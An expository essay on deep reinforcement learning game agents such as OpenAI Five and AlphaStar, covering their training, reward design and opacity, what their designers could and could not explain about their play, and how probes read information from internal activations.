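# Interpretability of deep reinforcement learning agents and whether their opacity supports attributing mental states

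## How game-playing agents are trained and why they are opaque

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to control an agent in an environment, often a game. A scoring rule assigns numbers to what happens in the environment, and a training algorithm adjusts the network over a very large number of decisions to increase the agent's total score. Such agents have beaten world champions at Go and the team video game Dota 2, and have reached professional level at the strategy game StarCraft II.

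The builders of game-playing agents can explain only part of what the agents do. Interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, has produced several methods, all with limits. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that if we can no longer predict or explain a system's behaviour from its design, we may describe it as we describe one another, saying that it believes an enemy is hiding in the trees, wants the tower or intends to attack. Whether this follows depends on what kind of ignorance this is and on what counts as a belief or an intention.

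The dispute concerns beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief represents how things are and guides its holder's actions. A desire favours some outcome. An intention is a commitment to a course of action that tends to persist while the agent carries it out. Whether the agent has conscious experience, meaning that it feels like something to be the agent, is a separate question. Someone can think that a Dota agent believes it is winning without thinking that it feels pleased.

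### Observations, actions and memory

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, from June 2018 to April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight over a square map, usually for about 45 minutes, until one team destroys the main building in the other's base. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. A few days later, OpenAI let the public play against the agent, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) includes among these wins the 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. The agent played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes.

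The game runs at 30 frames a second and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so one step lasts 0.133 seconds and a full game takes about 20,000 steps. At each step the agent receives an observation of about 16,000 numbers, including the position and health of up to 189 units, the state of each hero's abilities and items, and the time of day in the game. OpenAI supplied these numbers instead of screen images because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing resources needed. Like a human player, the agent gets no live information about parts of the map that its side cannot see.

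The agent outputs an action, which consists of a basic command such as move, attack or cast a spell, plus settings such as the target unit or a spot on the ground. In the games against OG, a hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 of these combinations available at an average step, depending on the hero, compared with about 35 legal moves for a chess player.

The policy is the learned function that turns the history of observations into a probability for each available action. The program then draws one action at random according to those probabilities. In OpenAI Five, the policy is a network with about 159 million parameters, or weights, 84% of which belong to an LSTM with 4,096 units. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which means that it passes a set of internal numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. This hidden state serves as the agent's memory, and no engineer decided what any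 of the 4,096 units should represent. Five copies of the network, with identical weights, control the five heroes, and each copy keeps its own hidden state.

Some of the behaviour a spectator sees does not come from the network. Hand-written rules control which items heroes buy, the order in which they improve their abilities, which items they keep ready for use, and the courier that carries purchases from the shop. OpenAI had been replacing such rules with learned behaviour, but stopped when the agent reached superhuman level with a few still in place. The complete explanation for why a hero bought a particular item is therefore that it was next on a hand-written list.

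### Reward, value and a fourteen-minute horizon

Training aims to increase the total reward, a numerical score, that an agent accumulates. In OpenAI Five, each hero receives 5 points for a win. But a win comes only after some 20,000 steps, which makes it hard to tell from that reward alone which decisions helped. OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards for outcomes that experienced players consider good: 0.006 for each unit of gold, 0.002 for each unit of experience, and between 2.25 and 6 for destroying various enemy buildings. It also added a penalty of 1 for dying. Team members chose these figures at the start, based on their own knowledge of the game, and changed them very little afterwards.

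Several corrections sit on top. The program subtracts the average reward of the enemy heroes, because whatever helps one team hurts the other. It shrinks every reward except the one for winning or losing by 40% for each ten minutes of game time, since the late game would otherwise swamp the early game. And a setting called team spirit, written τ, mixes a hero's own reward ρ with the team average ρ̄:

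r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

The parameter τ sets how much of their reward the five heroes share, from none at τ = 0 to all of it, split equally, at τ = 1. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training.

The full reward table is public, but single entries can mislead. Killing an enemy hero carries a reward of minus 0.6 because a kill also brings so much gold and experience that the designers reduced the total, not because OpenAI wanted to discourage killing. The extra signals are a help more than a necessity. In a small-scale run with reward only for the final result, the agent learned far more slowly but still came to beat a hand-coded bot consistently.

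In machine learning, the researcher designs the reward to communicate what the system should achieve, as Haas points out in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Reward in this sense is easy to confuse with something the agent wants. A standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto adds to the confusion with its reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected total reward. OpenAI used its reward to train the agent, but the reward is not among the 16,000 inputs, and the agent needed no reward signal to play OG. The reward helped to shape the network's weights, but a textbook definition cannot settle whether anything in those weights deserves to be called a desire.

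The agent also needs some way to credit steps that bring no reward themselves. In Haas's example, grinding coffee beans is not rewarding, but it has high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is. A value function captures this by estimating the total future reward the agent can expect from its current situation if it keeps following its current policy. In OpenAI Five, the same LSTM produces both the value estimate and the choice of action. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, compares the reward the agent went on to collect with the value function's prediction. It makes actions that did better than predicted more probable and actions that did worse less probable, and it limits how far the policy moves at each update.

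Future reward counts for less than immediate reward, by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. A reward one step away counts γ times its full amount, two steps away γ², and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives a rough measure of how many steps ahead the total reaches. Multiplying by the length of a step, T, turns it into game time, which Berner and colleagues call the horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ)

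OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 seconds early in training to 840 seconds, or 14 minutes, at the end. At 0.133 seconds per step, 840 seconds is about 6,300 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of γ = 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. With this discount factor, a reward 14 minutes away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 45 minutes away, the length of a whole game, counts for about 4%.

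To adjust the weights of a recurrent network, the training algorithm traces each error back through the earlier steps that contributed to it. OpenAI limited this tracing to 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. The objective covers a period almost 400 times longer.

The value function bridges this gap. Haas explains the idea with a weather forecast. Suppose that on Monday you put the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%, and on Tuesday you put it at 60%. You can lower Monday's forecast without waiting for Saturday, because Tuesday's was better informed. Value functions learn in the same way. Training adjusts each estimate towards a slightly later one, so over many rounds the effect of a victory reaches the earlier decisions that led to it. This explains how the agent can come to favour moves that pay off ten minutes later. It explains less well how the agent learns to remember. When information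 stored in the network's hidden state proves useful a minute later, training sends no correction back to the moment it was stored, so any habit of keeping information for that long had to arise indirectly.

A 14-minute horizon does not show that the agent plans 14 minutes ahead. The horizon describes how far ahead the training objective counts rewards, and leaves open what the network computes at any moment. A policy can favour moves with distant benefits without representing those benefits, much as a chess beginner castles early because a teacher said to. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training it with longer horizons, up to between 6 and 12 minutes. Its win rate against the original rose, with diminishing returns, and they conclude that the method can learn actions whose benefits come that much later. But they also trained a second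 agent, Rerun, from scratch with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

### Self-play, and play without search

OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself. In 80% of its training games the opponent was the current version of the network, and in the other 20% it was an earlier version, with preference given to those it still had trouble beating. Playing earlier versions guards against what the developers call strategy collapse, in which an agent learns to beat the latest version of itself but loses the ability to beat other opponents. The only contribution from human games was a list of the items that players usually buy, which OpenAI used to vary the scripted purchases during training.

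DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, used a similar LSTM, but its designers trained it differently, using statistics from human replays and a league of agents, some of which trained specifically to beat certain others.

Both differ from the Go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which use the rules of the game to search through possible continuations before each move, with a neural network helping to judge the resulting positions. This search leaves a record, so an engineer can look up which reply the program expected and which alternatives it rejected, although the judgements that guide the search may be as obscure as anything in OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five leaves no comparable record because it is model-free, meaning that its designers built in no explicit model of the game and no search through future moves. Its network runs once on the observations it receives and outputs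 an action. Training could still have produced something that works like a model or a plan inside the hidden state, and researchers have looked for this.

OpenAI did use search in one place, the choice of heroes before the game begins. This draft is itself competitive, and the pool of 17 heroes allows 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams. A separate program had the network estimate the chance of winning with each pair, then picked heroes by minimax, the textbook procedure of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Describing one draft, Berner and colleagues write that the program made two choices which "it believes to be optimal of course". Minimax is a few lines of well-understood code. People evidently use mental verbs for transparent systems too, so the use of these verbs is, by itself, little evidence that a system is opaque.

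### What the designers know and what they lack

McNeill (2022), in the talk *Interpreting opacity*, raises the puzzle that leading designers call artificial neural networks uninterpretable even though we know everything that goes on inside them. OpenAI had the training code, the reward table and all 158,502,815 weights of the final version. It could replay any game, print every intermediate number, and recompute the exact probability of each action given the same history of observations.

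When philosophers call such a network opaque, they mean that we lack an account of its computation in terms a person could use. Such an account would explain which features of the situation the network responds to, how it combines them, and why the result is a retreat rather than an attack.

An accident during the project shows how wide the gap can be. At an early stage, OpenAI varied the team-spirit setting from game to game and gave the network the current value through a block of 128 learned numbers. It soon dropped the idea, but removing parts of the network was awkward, so the engineers left the 128 numbers in place as a constant input. They could show mathematically that this input was equivalent to a small change in another set of constants. Then a team member who was debugging something else set the 128 numbers to zero, and the agent improved, winning about 55% of its games against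 the unaltered version. Random changes in other directions always made it worse. Berner and colleagues guess that training missed the improvement because the win rate rose while the shaped reward stayed about the same, but they write that they do not know why zero should be special.

The engineers understood where this block came from, where it sat in the network and that it was formally equivalent to something simpler, but they could not explain its effect on play. Their knowledge of the design was also incomplete. They set many details, "even some large ones", for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, because each full experiment cost too much.

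### Opacity, secrecy and size

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises Jenna Burrell's list of reasons for calling a system a black box: corporate or state secrecy, the observer's technical illiteracy, and the system's scale and complexity. A professional Dota player who faced OpenAI Five in 2019 encountered all three. Publishing the weights and teaching the player machine learning would have removed only the first two. OpenAI's own engineers had access to the weights and understood machine learning, but they still could not explain the 128 numbers.

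OpenAI Five's network is hard to understand both because it is large and complex and because its parts need not match human concepts. Size alone can make a system hard to follow. Nobody could hold a list of a million simple if-then rules in mind, even if each rule were clear. But Dota 2 itself consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a programmer who wants to know how much damage a spell does can find the line that specifies it, because people wrote the code in named parts, each with its own function. Nobody divided up OpenAI Five's network in this way, and training was under no pressure to produce parts that match our concepts. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls this representational opacity. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports his observation, made with Rafael Alvarado, that opaque representations have features "that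 do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts". Patient study might still explain a small network with such features, but a large one like OpenAI Five's is much harder to understand.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish prediction opacity, which concerns what the finished network has learned, from learning opacity, which concerns how its weights changed during training. Designers have full access to the training process, so learning opacity cannot be due to secrecy either. Stein and Raidl trace it to features that training shares with complex systems in nature: small differences in the starting weights can grow, each update depends on the results of earlier ones, and the outcome is sensitive to the training data. Because these features are fundamental to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the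 opacity cannot be eliminated.

Their analysis covers networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Self-play ought to make the problem worse, because the agent's own behaviour generates the data it learns from next. The Rerun experiment provides a likely example. The Divine Rapier is an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, and the enemy can pick it up. Rerun's agents became less skilled when they began to use Rapiers, and started improving again after the developers banned the item. The original OpenAI Five had no such trouble, and Berner and colleagues suspect this was because it encountered the Rapier only after team spirit had reached 1.

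The argument for attributing mental states draws mainly on prediction opacity. It starts from the fact that we cannot say what the trained agent is doing, regardless of how it was trained.

### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a particular knower at a particular time if that knower, given its nature, cannot know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements. *Epistemic Control* quotes this as a definition of "essential" opacity. By this standard OpenAI Five is opaque to every human being, since nobody can survey 159 million weights at work over 20,000 steps, but it need not be opaque to a differently built knower. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further, claiming that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice with regard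 to core aspects of their training and functioning. The evidence from OpenAI Five supports only a weaker claim, that a capable team using the methods of 2019 could not explain certain things. New methods may change what the same people can know about the same weights.

The word "relevant" in Humphreys's definition means that opacity also depends on the question being asked. A tournament organiser can learn how strong an agent is from the results of thousands of games, without knowing how it works internally. Philosophers known as computational reliabilists hold that we are justified in believing a process's results if the process mostly gives trustworthy ones. An engineer who asks why training has slowed down can often find out from the logs. It is harder to explain why a hero turned back from a tower that it was about to destroy. The complete list of multiplications that produced the retreat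 is an explanation in one sense, but it doesn't give a person a useful reason for the move.

Whether it is true of the agent that "its design no longer lets us predict it" depends on who is predicting. With a computer and the weights, OpenAI could calculate the agent's exact action probabilities for any history of observations. A person watching the game could not, because they would have no time to run the network and no way to read it. Anyone who argues from the agent's opacity to its having beliefs and desires has to specify which of these observers they mean.

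## What designers could and could not explain from watching the agents play

An agent's designers are better placed than anyone else to explain its behaviour, since they know how they trained it and can watch as many of its games as they like. The developers of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar have discussed their agents' play in papers, blog posts and interviews, and OpenAI's team also answered players' questions online. They could name a cause in the training for some behaviours, but they could only describe others and had to guess at the reasons for a few.

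### How OpenAI Five's play changed

In early August 2018, OpenAI Five played three games against a team of strong players, four of whom had played professionally. It won the first two and lost the third, in which the audience picked its heroes (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost both its games at The International, Dota 2's world championship. OpenAI attributed these losses to too little training, bugs and the remaining hand-written rules. From October until the match against OG the following April, the agent won all twelve of its major games against professional teams. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement to training with eight times more computation.

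More training explains why the agent got stronger, but not how its play changed. Berner and colleagues call the agent's style "difficult to analyze rigorously", add that the reward settings probably influenced it, and broadly summarize what human players told them.

Early in training, the agent went for large group fights instead of gathering resources for later. It could win in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but if the enemy avoided those fights, the agent fell behind, could not recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later in training, it began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do. It still used group fights to press a large advantage, but when it was behind, it avoided them and gathered resources.

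The final agent kept some habits that human players found odd. People usually assign each hero to one part of the map and move it only occasionally, whereas OpenAI Five moved heroes back and forth much more often. It attacked with heroes that were low on health, which people tend to play carefully. It was also quick to use up items and to use abilities that take a long time to recharge, both of which people tend to save for a better opportunity.

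Berner and colleagues write that the agent seemed to have "a very finely-tuned understanding" of when a low-health attack was worth the risk. An analysis of the OG match by the Dota 2 statistics site Dotabuff (2019) suggests a simpler explanation. Human players cannot know exactly how much health a hero will have left after an enemy spell, but OpenAI Five receives exact health figures as input, so it has much of what it needs to work this out. This makes such attacks less surprising, though it does not show that the network performs this calculation.

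More recent work tries to replace players' impressions of style with measurements. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, sorts game situations into a limited number of discrete states and compares what different players do in them. Lin applied such measures to racing games, Atari games and Go. One test in Go was to tell 200 players apart. OpenAI could have used such a tool to measure how much its agent's style had changed between two dates, but would still have needed a separate explanation of why it changed.

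### Mistakes with a traceable cause

OpenAI had more success explaining some of the agent's weaknesses. It drafted heroes using the network's estimates of its chance of winning, so the developers could see which heroes these estimates favoured. They favoured Sniper, which matches human opinion, but ranked Earthshaker lower than people do.

Earthshaker's best-known skill, Fissure, raises a long ridge of rock that heroes cannot walk through. Berner and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the agent's trouble with the geometry of this skill, which made Earthshaker do worse than other heroes in training games. OpenAI team member nadipity hosted a question-and-answer session on Reddit during the public test in April 2019, where a user pointed out that the agent's inputs leave out the ridge's position. The agent can detect the rock only when a hero tries to walk somewhere and ends up on an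 unexpected path. A developer agreed, and said that in any engineering effort there are observations "that we forget to integrate".

This explanation is fairly complete. OpenAI left the ridge out of the inputs, so the agent used the skill badly, won less often with Earthshaker in training, and learned to predict a lower chance of winning with that hero. OpenAI could have confirmed this by adding the missing input and retraining the agent, but does not report doing so.

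Other gaps in the inputs had similar effects. The agent's heroes would walk into the area covered by Sniper's Shrapnel spell, take damage and walk out again, because the inputs did not show where the spell was. For a long time the agent also failed to attack a missile fired by the hero Gyrocopter, until the developers realised that they had not enabled it to see and attack the missile.

Sometimes the problem came from the agent's experience in training. Roshan is a powerful monster that stays in one place and yields a valuable item when killed. Early in training the heroes were too weak to beat it, so the agent learned never to go near it. By the time they were strong enough, the agent had stopped trying, so it couldn't discover that they could win. To correct this, OpenAI set Roshan's health randomly in each training game, from zero to the full amount, so that the heroes would sometimes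 win easily.

The developers made a similar diagnosis when, at one stage, all five heroes stuck together in a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and fought whoever came their way. They thought the agent was stuck with a strategy that brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. They began assigning heroes to lanes at random, with a penalty of 0.15 for every second a hero spent in the wrong one. When they later compared training with and without this rule, they found little benefit and concluded that it may not have been necessary. Their diagnosis may still have been right, but without that comparison they would probably have kept believing that the rule had solved the problem.

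### Explanations that remained guesses

When a hero dies, its player can pay gold to bring it back immediately. Human professionals rarely do this early in a game, but OpenAI Five did it against OG. Dotabuff judged that these early buybacks worked because they preserved the team's lead in experience and let it fight at full strength. The network learned this habit in training, since OpenAI had stopped scripting buybacks in December 2018.

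Player.One reports that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, explained the buybacks by saying that AI generally favours short-term gains while human teams plan for the long term. This is hard to reconcile with a training objective that had a 14-minute horizon. Another possible explanation is the reward table. A hero earns reward for gaining gold and loses none of it when the gold is spent, so buying back does not directly reduce its reward. Both explanations fit the games, and Berner and colleagues report no experiment that would distinguish between them.

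The agent's use of wards was harder still to explain. A ward is an item that a hero places on the ground to reveal the area around it. In 2018, heroes often dropped wards in the direction they were walking. OpenAI suspected that the network used the same output to choose where to move and where to place a ward, and mostly learned to use it for movement. The developers split the output in two, but in 2019 players still saw the agent drop four wards on the same spot, and one player asked why.

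One developer in the Reddit session suggested that the agent was using wards to free item slots for more valuable items, but added that "we can only theorize". The host pointed out that a script bought the wards, and that heroes often used unwanted deliveries right away when their slots were full. Another developer called warding a "weird" mystery and was fairly sure that the agent had been better at it the previous August.

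The same developer listed another apparent failure. Each lane into the enemy base has two barracks, one for melee soldiers and one for ranged soldiers. Human players prefer to destroy the melee barracks first, and the agent had not learned to do so. But the developer allowed for a small chance that "we're all wrong here". The agent was by then stronger than the people judging it, so a departure from human practice could be an error or an improvement. Even when the developers were sure something had gone wrong, they often could not tell whether the task was hard to learn or they had introduced a bug.

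They also had no good explanation for why OpenAI Five won about 5 percentage points more often from the Radiant side than from the Dire side. Human players have a similar advantage on the Radiant side, and many attribute it to the camera angle, but the agent has no camera. OpenAI's testers noticed that the agent chose targets somewhat differently on the two sides, which may partly explain the gap.

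OpenAI had trained the agent only by self-play, and its developers assumed that it would need special training to cooperate with people. When they let humans take over some of the heroes on its team, they were "very surprised" at how well this worked. Sheever, a Dota commentator who played alongside the agent, said that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point" and that the hero had believed in her.

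The reward settings explain part of this. Because the heroes fully shared their rewards by the end of training, a hero's death reduced its own reward no more than its teammates' rewards. Training therefore gave heroes no incentive to protect themselves when doing so hurt the team. But the reward settings do not explain why the behaviour carried over to human teammates, who play differently from copies of the network. One developer said the developers had not yet fully researched how the agent behaved with human teammates.

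So some of these gaps were due to a lack of time. OpenAI likewise had not investigated why an agent trained on up to 25 heroes was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match. An argument from our inability to explain an agent needs cases where people tried to explain it and failed. The ward problem is closer to such a case than the cooperation with humans is, since the developers had already changed the network once to fix it.

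### What the public test revealed

OpenAI ran the public test from 18 to 21 April 2019 to find out whether anyone could beat the agent reliably. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 of the 7,257 games. Excluding games that people abandoned, the agent lost about 1%.

According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, about 459 games passed before the first human win. OpenAI had stopped all learning for the event, so everyone faced the same fixed network and could repeat whatever worked, as a few teams did. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row.

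ONE Esports describes how the most successful team won its ten games in a row. Its players avoided fights and attacked buildings in separate lanes. They killed the agent's computer-controlled soldiers before they could reach the base, because buildings take much less damage when no enemy soldiers are nearby. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and attack buildings. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, then quickly destroyed the main building once it was exposed, because the agent was slow to defend it.

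Self-play probably contributed to these weaknesses. The agent trained against copies of itself, which tended to fight as a group, so it would have had little practice against a team that avoided fights. The hand-written rules may have contributed too. Brockman called the scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", while listing invisibility among the things the agent could still learn. Scripted and learnable weaknesses are hard to separate in practice, because detecting invisible heroes usually requires special items, and a script bought the agent's items.

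According to PCGamesInsider.biz, Brockman also told reporters that players had catalogued every weakness without finding the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots. That may be true for most players, but a skilled team won ten times in a row, which shows that it had found a repeatable method. The existence of such a method can't be inferred from the overall win rate of 99.4%.

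### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players each choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gather resources, and build a base and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar chose from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Its main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, however long the game lasted.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, as they describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The network learned to predict a human player's next action at each step, using 971,000 replays of games by players in the top 22%. The researchers then refined it on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players.

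The network also received a summary of the human player's strategy, written z. This consisted of the first 20 units and buildings that the player made, together with a record of which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The probability of an action a at time t therefore depends on this summary as well as on the history of the game, s:

π(aₜ | sₜ, z)

When the agent's reinforcement learning began, DeepMind often gave it a summary from a human game and rewarded it for following that strategy. DeepMind also penalised the agent throughout for moving away from the action probabilities it had learned by imitation.

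The human data was meant to keep the agent from settling on one strategy too early. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more games, so trial and error pushes it back towards ground units. Human examples keep it trying aircraft for long enough to improve. In a simplified experiment, an agent trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for one trained with all the uses of human data. On this scale, a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in opponent scores 418.

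DeepMind also had to guard against strategy collapse, because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. It created a league, which kept frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents. The main agents, which DeepMind wanted to make as strong as possible, played partly against themselves and partly against these frozen copies. In choosing a copy, the program gave each one a weight of

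(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the main agent's chance of beating that copy and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. A copy that the agent always beats has a weight of zero.

The league also contained agents trained to find weaknesses. Main exploiters trained against the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Exploiters did not need to be good all-round players, and DeepMind regularly reset them to the imitation network so that they would look for new weaknesses. Over 44 days, twelve agents in training produced almost 900 frozen players.

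DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously in ranked online games, with a limited camera view and at most 22 actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar was free to choose its own strategy. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races (rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg), and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. OpenAI's public test had let people try this, and researchers have since found exploitable weaknesses even in superhuman Go programs.

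### A gap in the wall, and other oddities

StarCraft players often build a wall of buildings across the entrance to their base. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, a journalist describes watching AlphaStar plug a deliberate gap in such a wall with a single unit. The journalist asked whether the exploiters had caused this. Oriol Vinyals, a lead researcher, said it came from ordinary reinforcement learning but "especially" from the exploiters, since an exploiter would probably sneak through an imperfect wall.

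DeepMind's experiments suggest that exploiters made the agents stronger. The main agents' rating was 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters, and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. But these ratings do not show where the wall tactic came from. Human players also leave a gap one unit wide and block it with a unit, so AlphaStar may have learned the tactic from replays before it played against an exploiter. The exploiters would then explain why it kept using the tactic. DeepMind could test this by comparing how often the agent left the gap open after imitation alone, after training without exploiters, and after training with them.

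One change in AlphaStar's play had a clearer cause. Dario Wünsch, a professional player known as TLO who worked with DeepMind, saw more varied strategies soon after DeepMind tightened the limit on the agent's actions. Before that, the agent often relied on one type of unit and ended the game with a single, perfectly executed attack. In an experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, allowing more actions lowered the agent's rating, which is consistent with his account. They suggest that, with more actions allowed, the agent may have spent more of its training perfecting its control of units than learning different strategies.

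Professional players disagreed about how strange the final agent's play was. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer called it "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how many of the game's possibilities human professionals had explored. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz could still spot weaknesses. Wünsch did not find its control superhuman and had seen it blow up its own units.

AlphaStar made more workers than professionals usually do, and some players thought this protected its income against raids. But two years later, followers of the top Korean league had not seen professionals adopt the idea. As with OpenAI Five's barracks, even experts could not tell by watching whether an unusual choice was a good one.

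### Sorting the behaviours

The table sorts the main examples by how fully the designers could explain them. "Traced" means that the designers identified something specific in the training that probably produced the behaviour, even if they did not confirm this by experiment.

| Result | Behaviour | Proposed cause | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced | OpenAI Five gives Earthshaker a low rating | The inputs omit Fissure's ridge | Strong, though OpenAI reports no retraining with the ridge included |
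| Traced | OpenAI Five avoids Roshan | Defeats early in training | Plausible, and the basis for OpenAI's remedy |
| Traced | Early AlphaStar relies on one type of unit | A loose limit on actions | Play became more varied under a tighter limit |
| Traced in part | AlphaStar plugs the gap in its wall | Pressure from exploiters | Plausible, but imitation could also produce it |
| Described | OpenAI Five moves from group fights to concentrating resources | None beyond further training | Comments from human players |
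| Described | OpenAI Five moves heroes often, attacks at low health and uses abilities early | Some influence from the reward | No test of any particular reward |
| Described | OpenAI Five buys heroes back early | A preference for short-term gains | Weak, given the 14-minute horizon |
| Unexplained | OpenAI Five drops several wards in one place | Full item slots, scripted purchases | Guesses by the developers |
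| Unexplained | OpenAI Five does not put the melee barracks first | None | The choice may even be correct |
| Unexplained | OpenAI Five cooperates with humans | Shared reward, in part | Does not explain the transfer to human partners |

In the cases that designers traced, the cause was something people had set up and could inspect, such as the inputs, the limit on actions or the choice of opponents. The designers could find it without knowing how the network worked. This method does little to explain why the network responds as it does to inputs and rewards that are set up correctly.

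### Did AlphaStar reason about strategy?

Wünsch said AlphaStar was "very skilled at assessing its strategic position" and knew when to fight. After DeepMind released the replays, people who followed both StarCraft and AI research argued about whether such descriptions were accurate.

Sceptics held that AlphaStar had a few good strategies for each race and executed them extremely well, but hardly adapted them to its opponent. In their view, it never reasoned that "if I do this, they could do that, so I should do something else". League training served the same purpose. When one agent found a counter to a strategy, agents that used the strategy lost, and training moved them towards something better. The resulting play would look like foresight in familiar situations but fail in unfamiliar ones.

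Their best evidence was how AlphaStar placed its buildings. Any one placement matters little, but together they determine whether a base can be defended. In one game as Terran, AlphaStar trapped its own new units by surrounding them with factories. Terran factories can fly, so it could have moved one out of the way. Instead it destroyed one and started rebuilding it in the same place before the units had left. In another game it placed supply depots, which can be raised to form a barrier, at the front of its base, but it left gaps between them and raised them only after the enemy had run inside. It seemed to have learned that good players put depots there and raise them under attack, without learning that the barrier is meant to keep the enemy out.

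Other participants objected that reasoning about consequences is a kind of computation, and that training might produce it like any other. They pointed to the network inside AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games. Even without search, this network plays at a professional level, including in positions that did not come up in training. They argued that it must therefore do more than look up stored responses, and they saw no reason to assume that AlphaStar's network did not.

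The sceptics answered that the Go network had learned from the results of search, which covered many continuations that never occurred in a game. AlphaStar could not learn this way because StarCraft's hidden information and enormous number of actions rule out that kind of search. The reply was that the Go network, too, trained only on positions from games it actually played. On this view, search makes learning faster and more stable, perhaps by a factor of ten, but does not produce a different kind of result.

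Some of the evidence changed as people looked more closely. One observer claimed that AlphaStar scouted enemy armies but never enemy buildings, then withdrew the claim after seeing a game in which it checked for a particular building. Another participant found that the game with the trapped units came from a version halfway through training, although the person who had asked about that game expected the final version to make similar mistakes.

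A later version of AlphaStar won four of five games against the 2018 world champion, Joona Sotala, known as Serral. In the game it lost, it kept building units suited to stopping an early attack while his late-game army repeatedly destroyed them. Another strong player at the same event won seven of ten games against it and seemed to have worked out how to beat it by the end.

These games support the sceptics' claim that AlphaStar coped badly with situations outside its training. They are weaker evidence that it did no reasoning at all, since a player can reason badly or consider too few possibilities. Its victories don't settle the question either, because training in the league could have given it a good response to most of what a human opponent was likely to try.

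OpenAI's developers got a similar question in the Reddit session, when a player suggested that OpenAI Five only reacted to what it could see. One developer answered that it was hard to relate how the agent works to how humans reason, and that the agent might be countering strategies from its training even if nobody could see it reason explicitly. Whether either network represents an opponent's possible responses before it acts depends on its internal activations, which replays do not record.

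## Reading knowledge and plans from an agent's internal activations

Berner and colleagues asked whether OpenAI Five plans its attacks on enemy towers, the buildings that guard the lanes, or just happens to "opportunistically deal the most damage possible" over the next few seconds. Because either process could produce the same moves, they tried to predict what each hero would do later from the agent's hidden state.

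Researchers used a probe, a small separate model trained to read a specific fact or future event from a network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs.

### How researchers train and test a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent's hidden state contains the information that an enemy is nearby. The researcher freezes the agent's weights, lets it play many games, and at each step saves the hidden state together with the correct answer, which the game program can supply. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the games and tests it on the rest. Splitting the data by whole games matters because the hidden state often changes little between steps, so a probe trained on step 500 of a game could get step 501 right just by memorising the answer for step 500.

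The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state, h₁ to hₙ, by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

For a yes-or-no question, logistic regression converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts the probe's weights but not the agent's.

The probe's accuracy means little until the researcher compares it with something. If an enemy is nearby in only 10% of steps, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of what reinforcement learning agents keep track of, corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining gap the probe closes:

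recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

Here "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer. A probe with 95% accuracy in the example has a recovery of 0.5.

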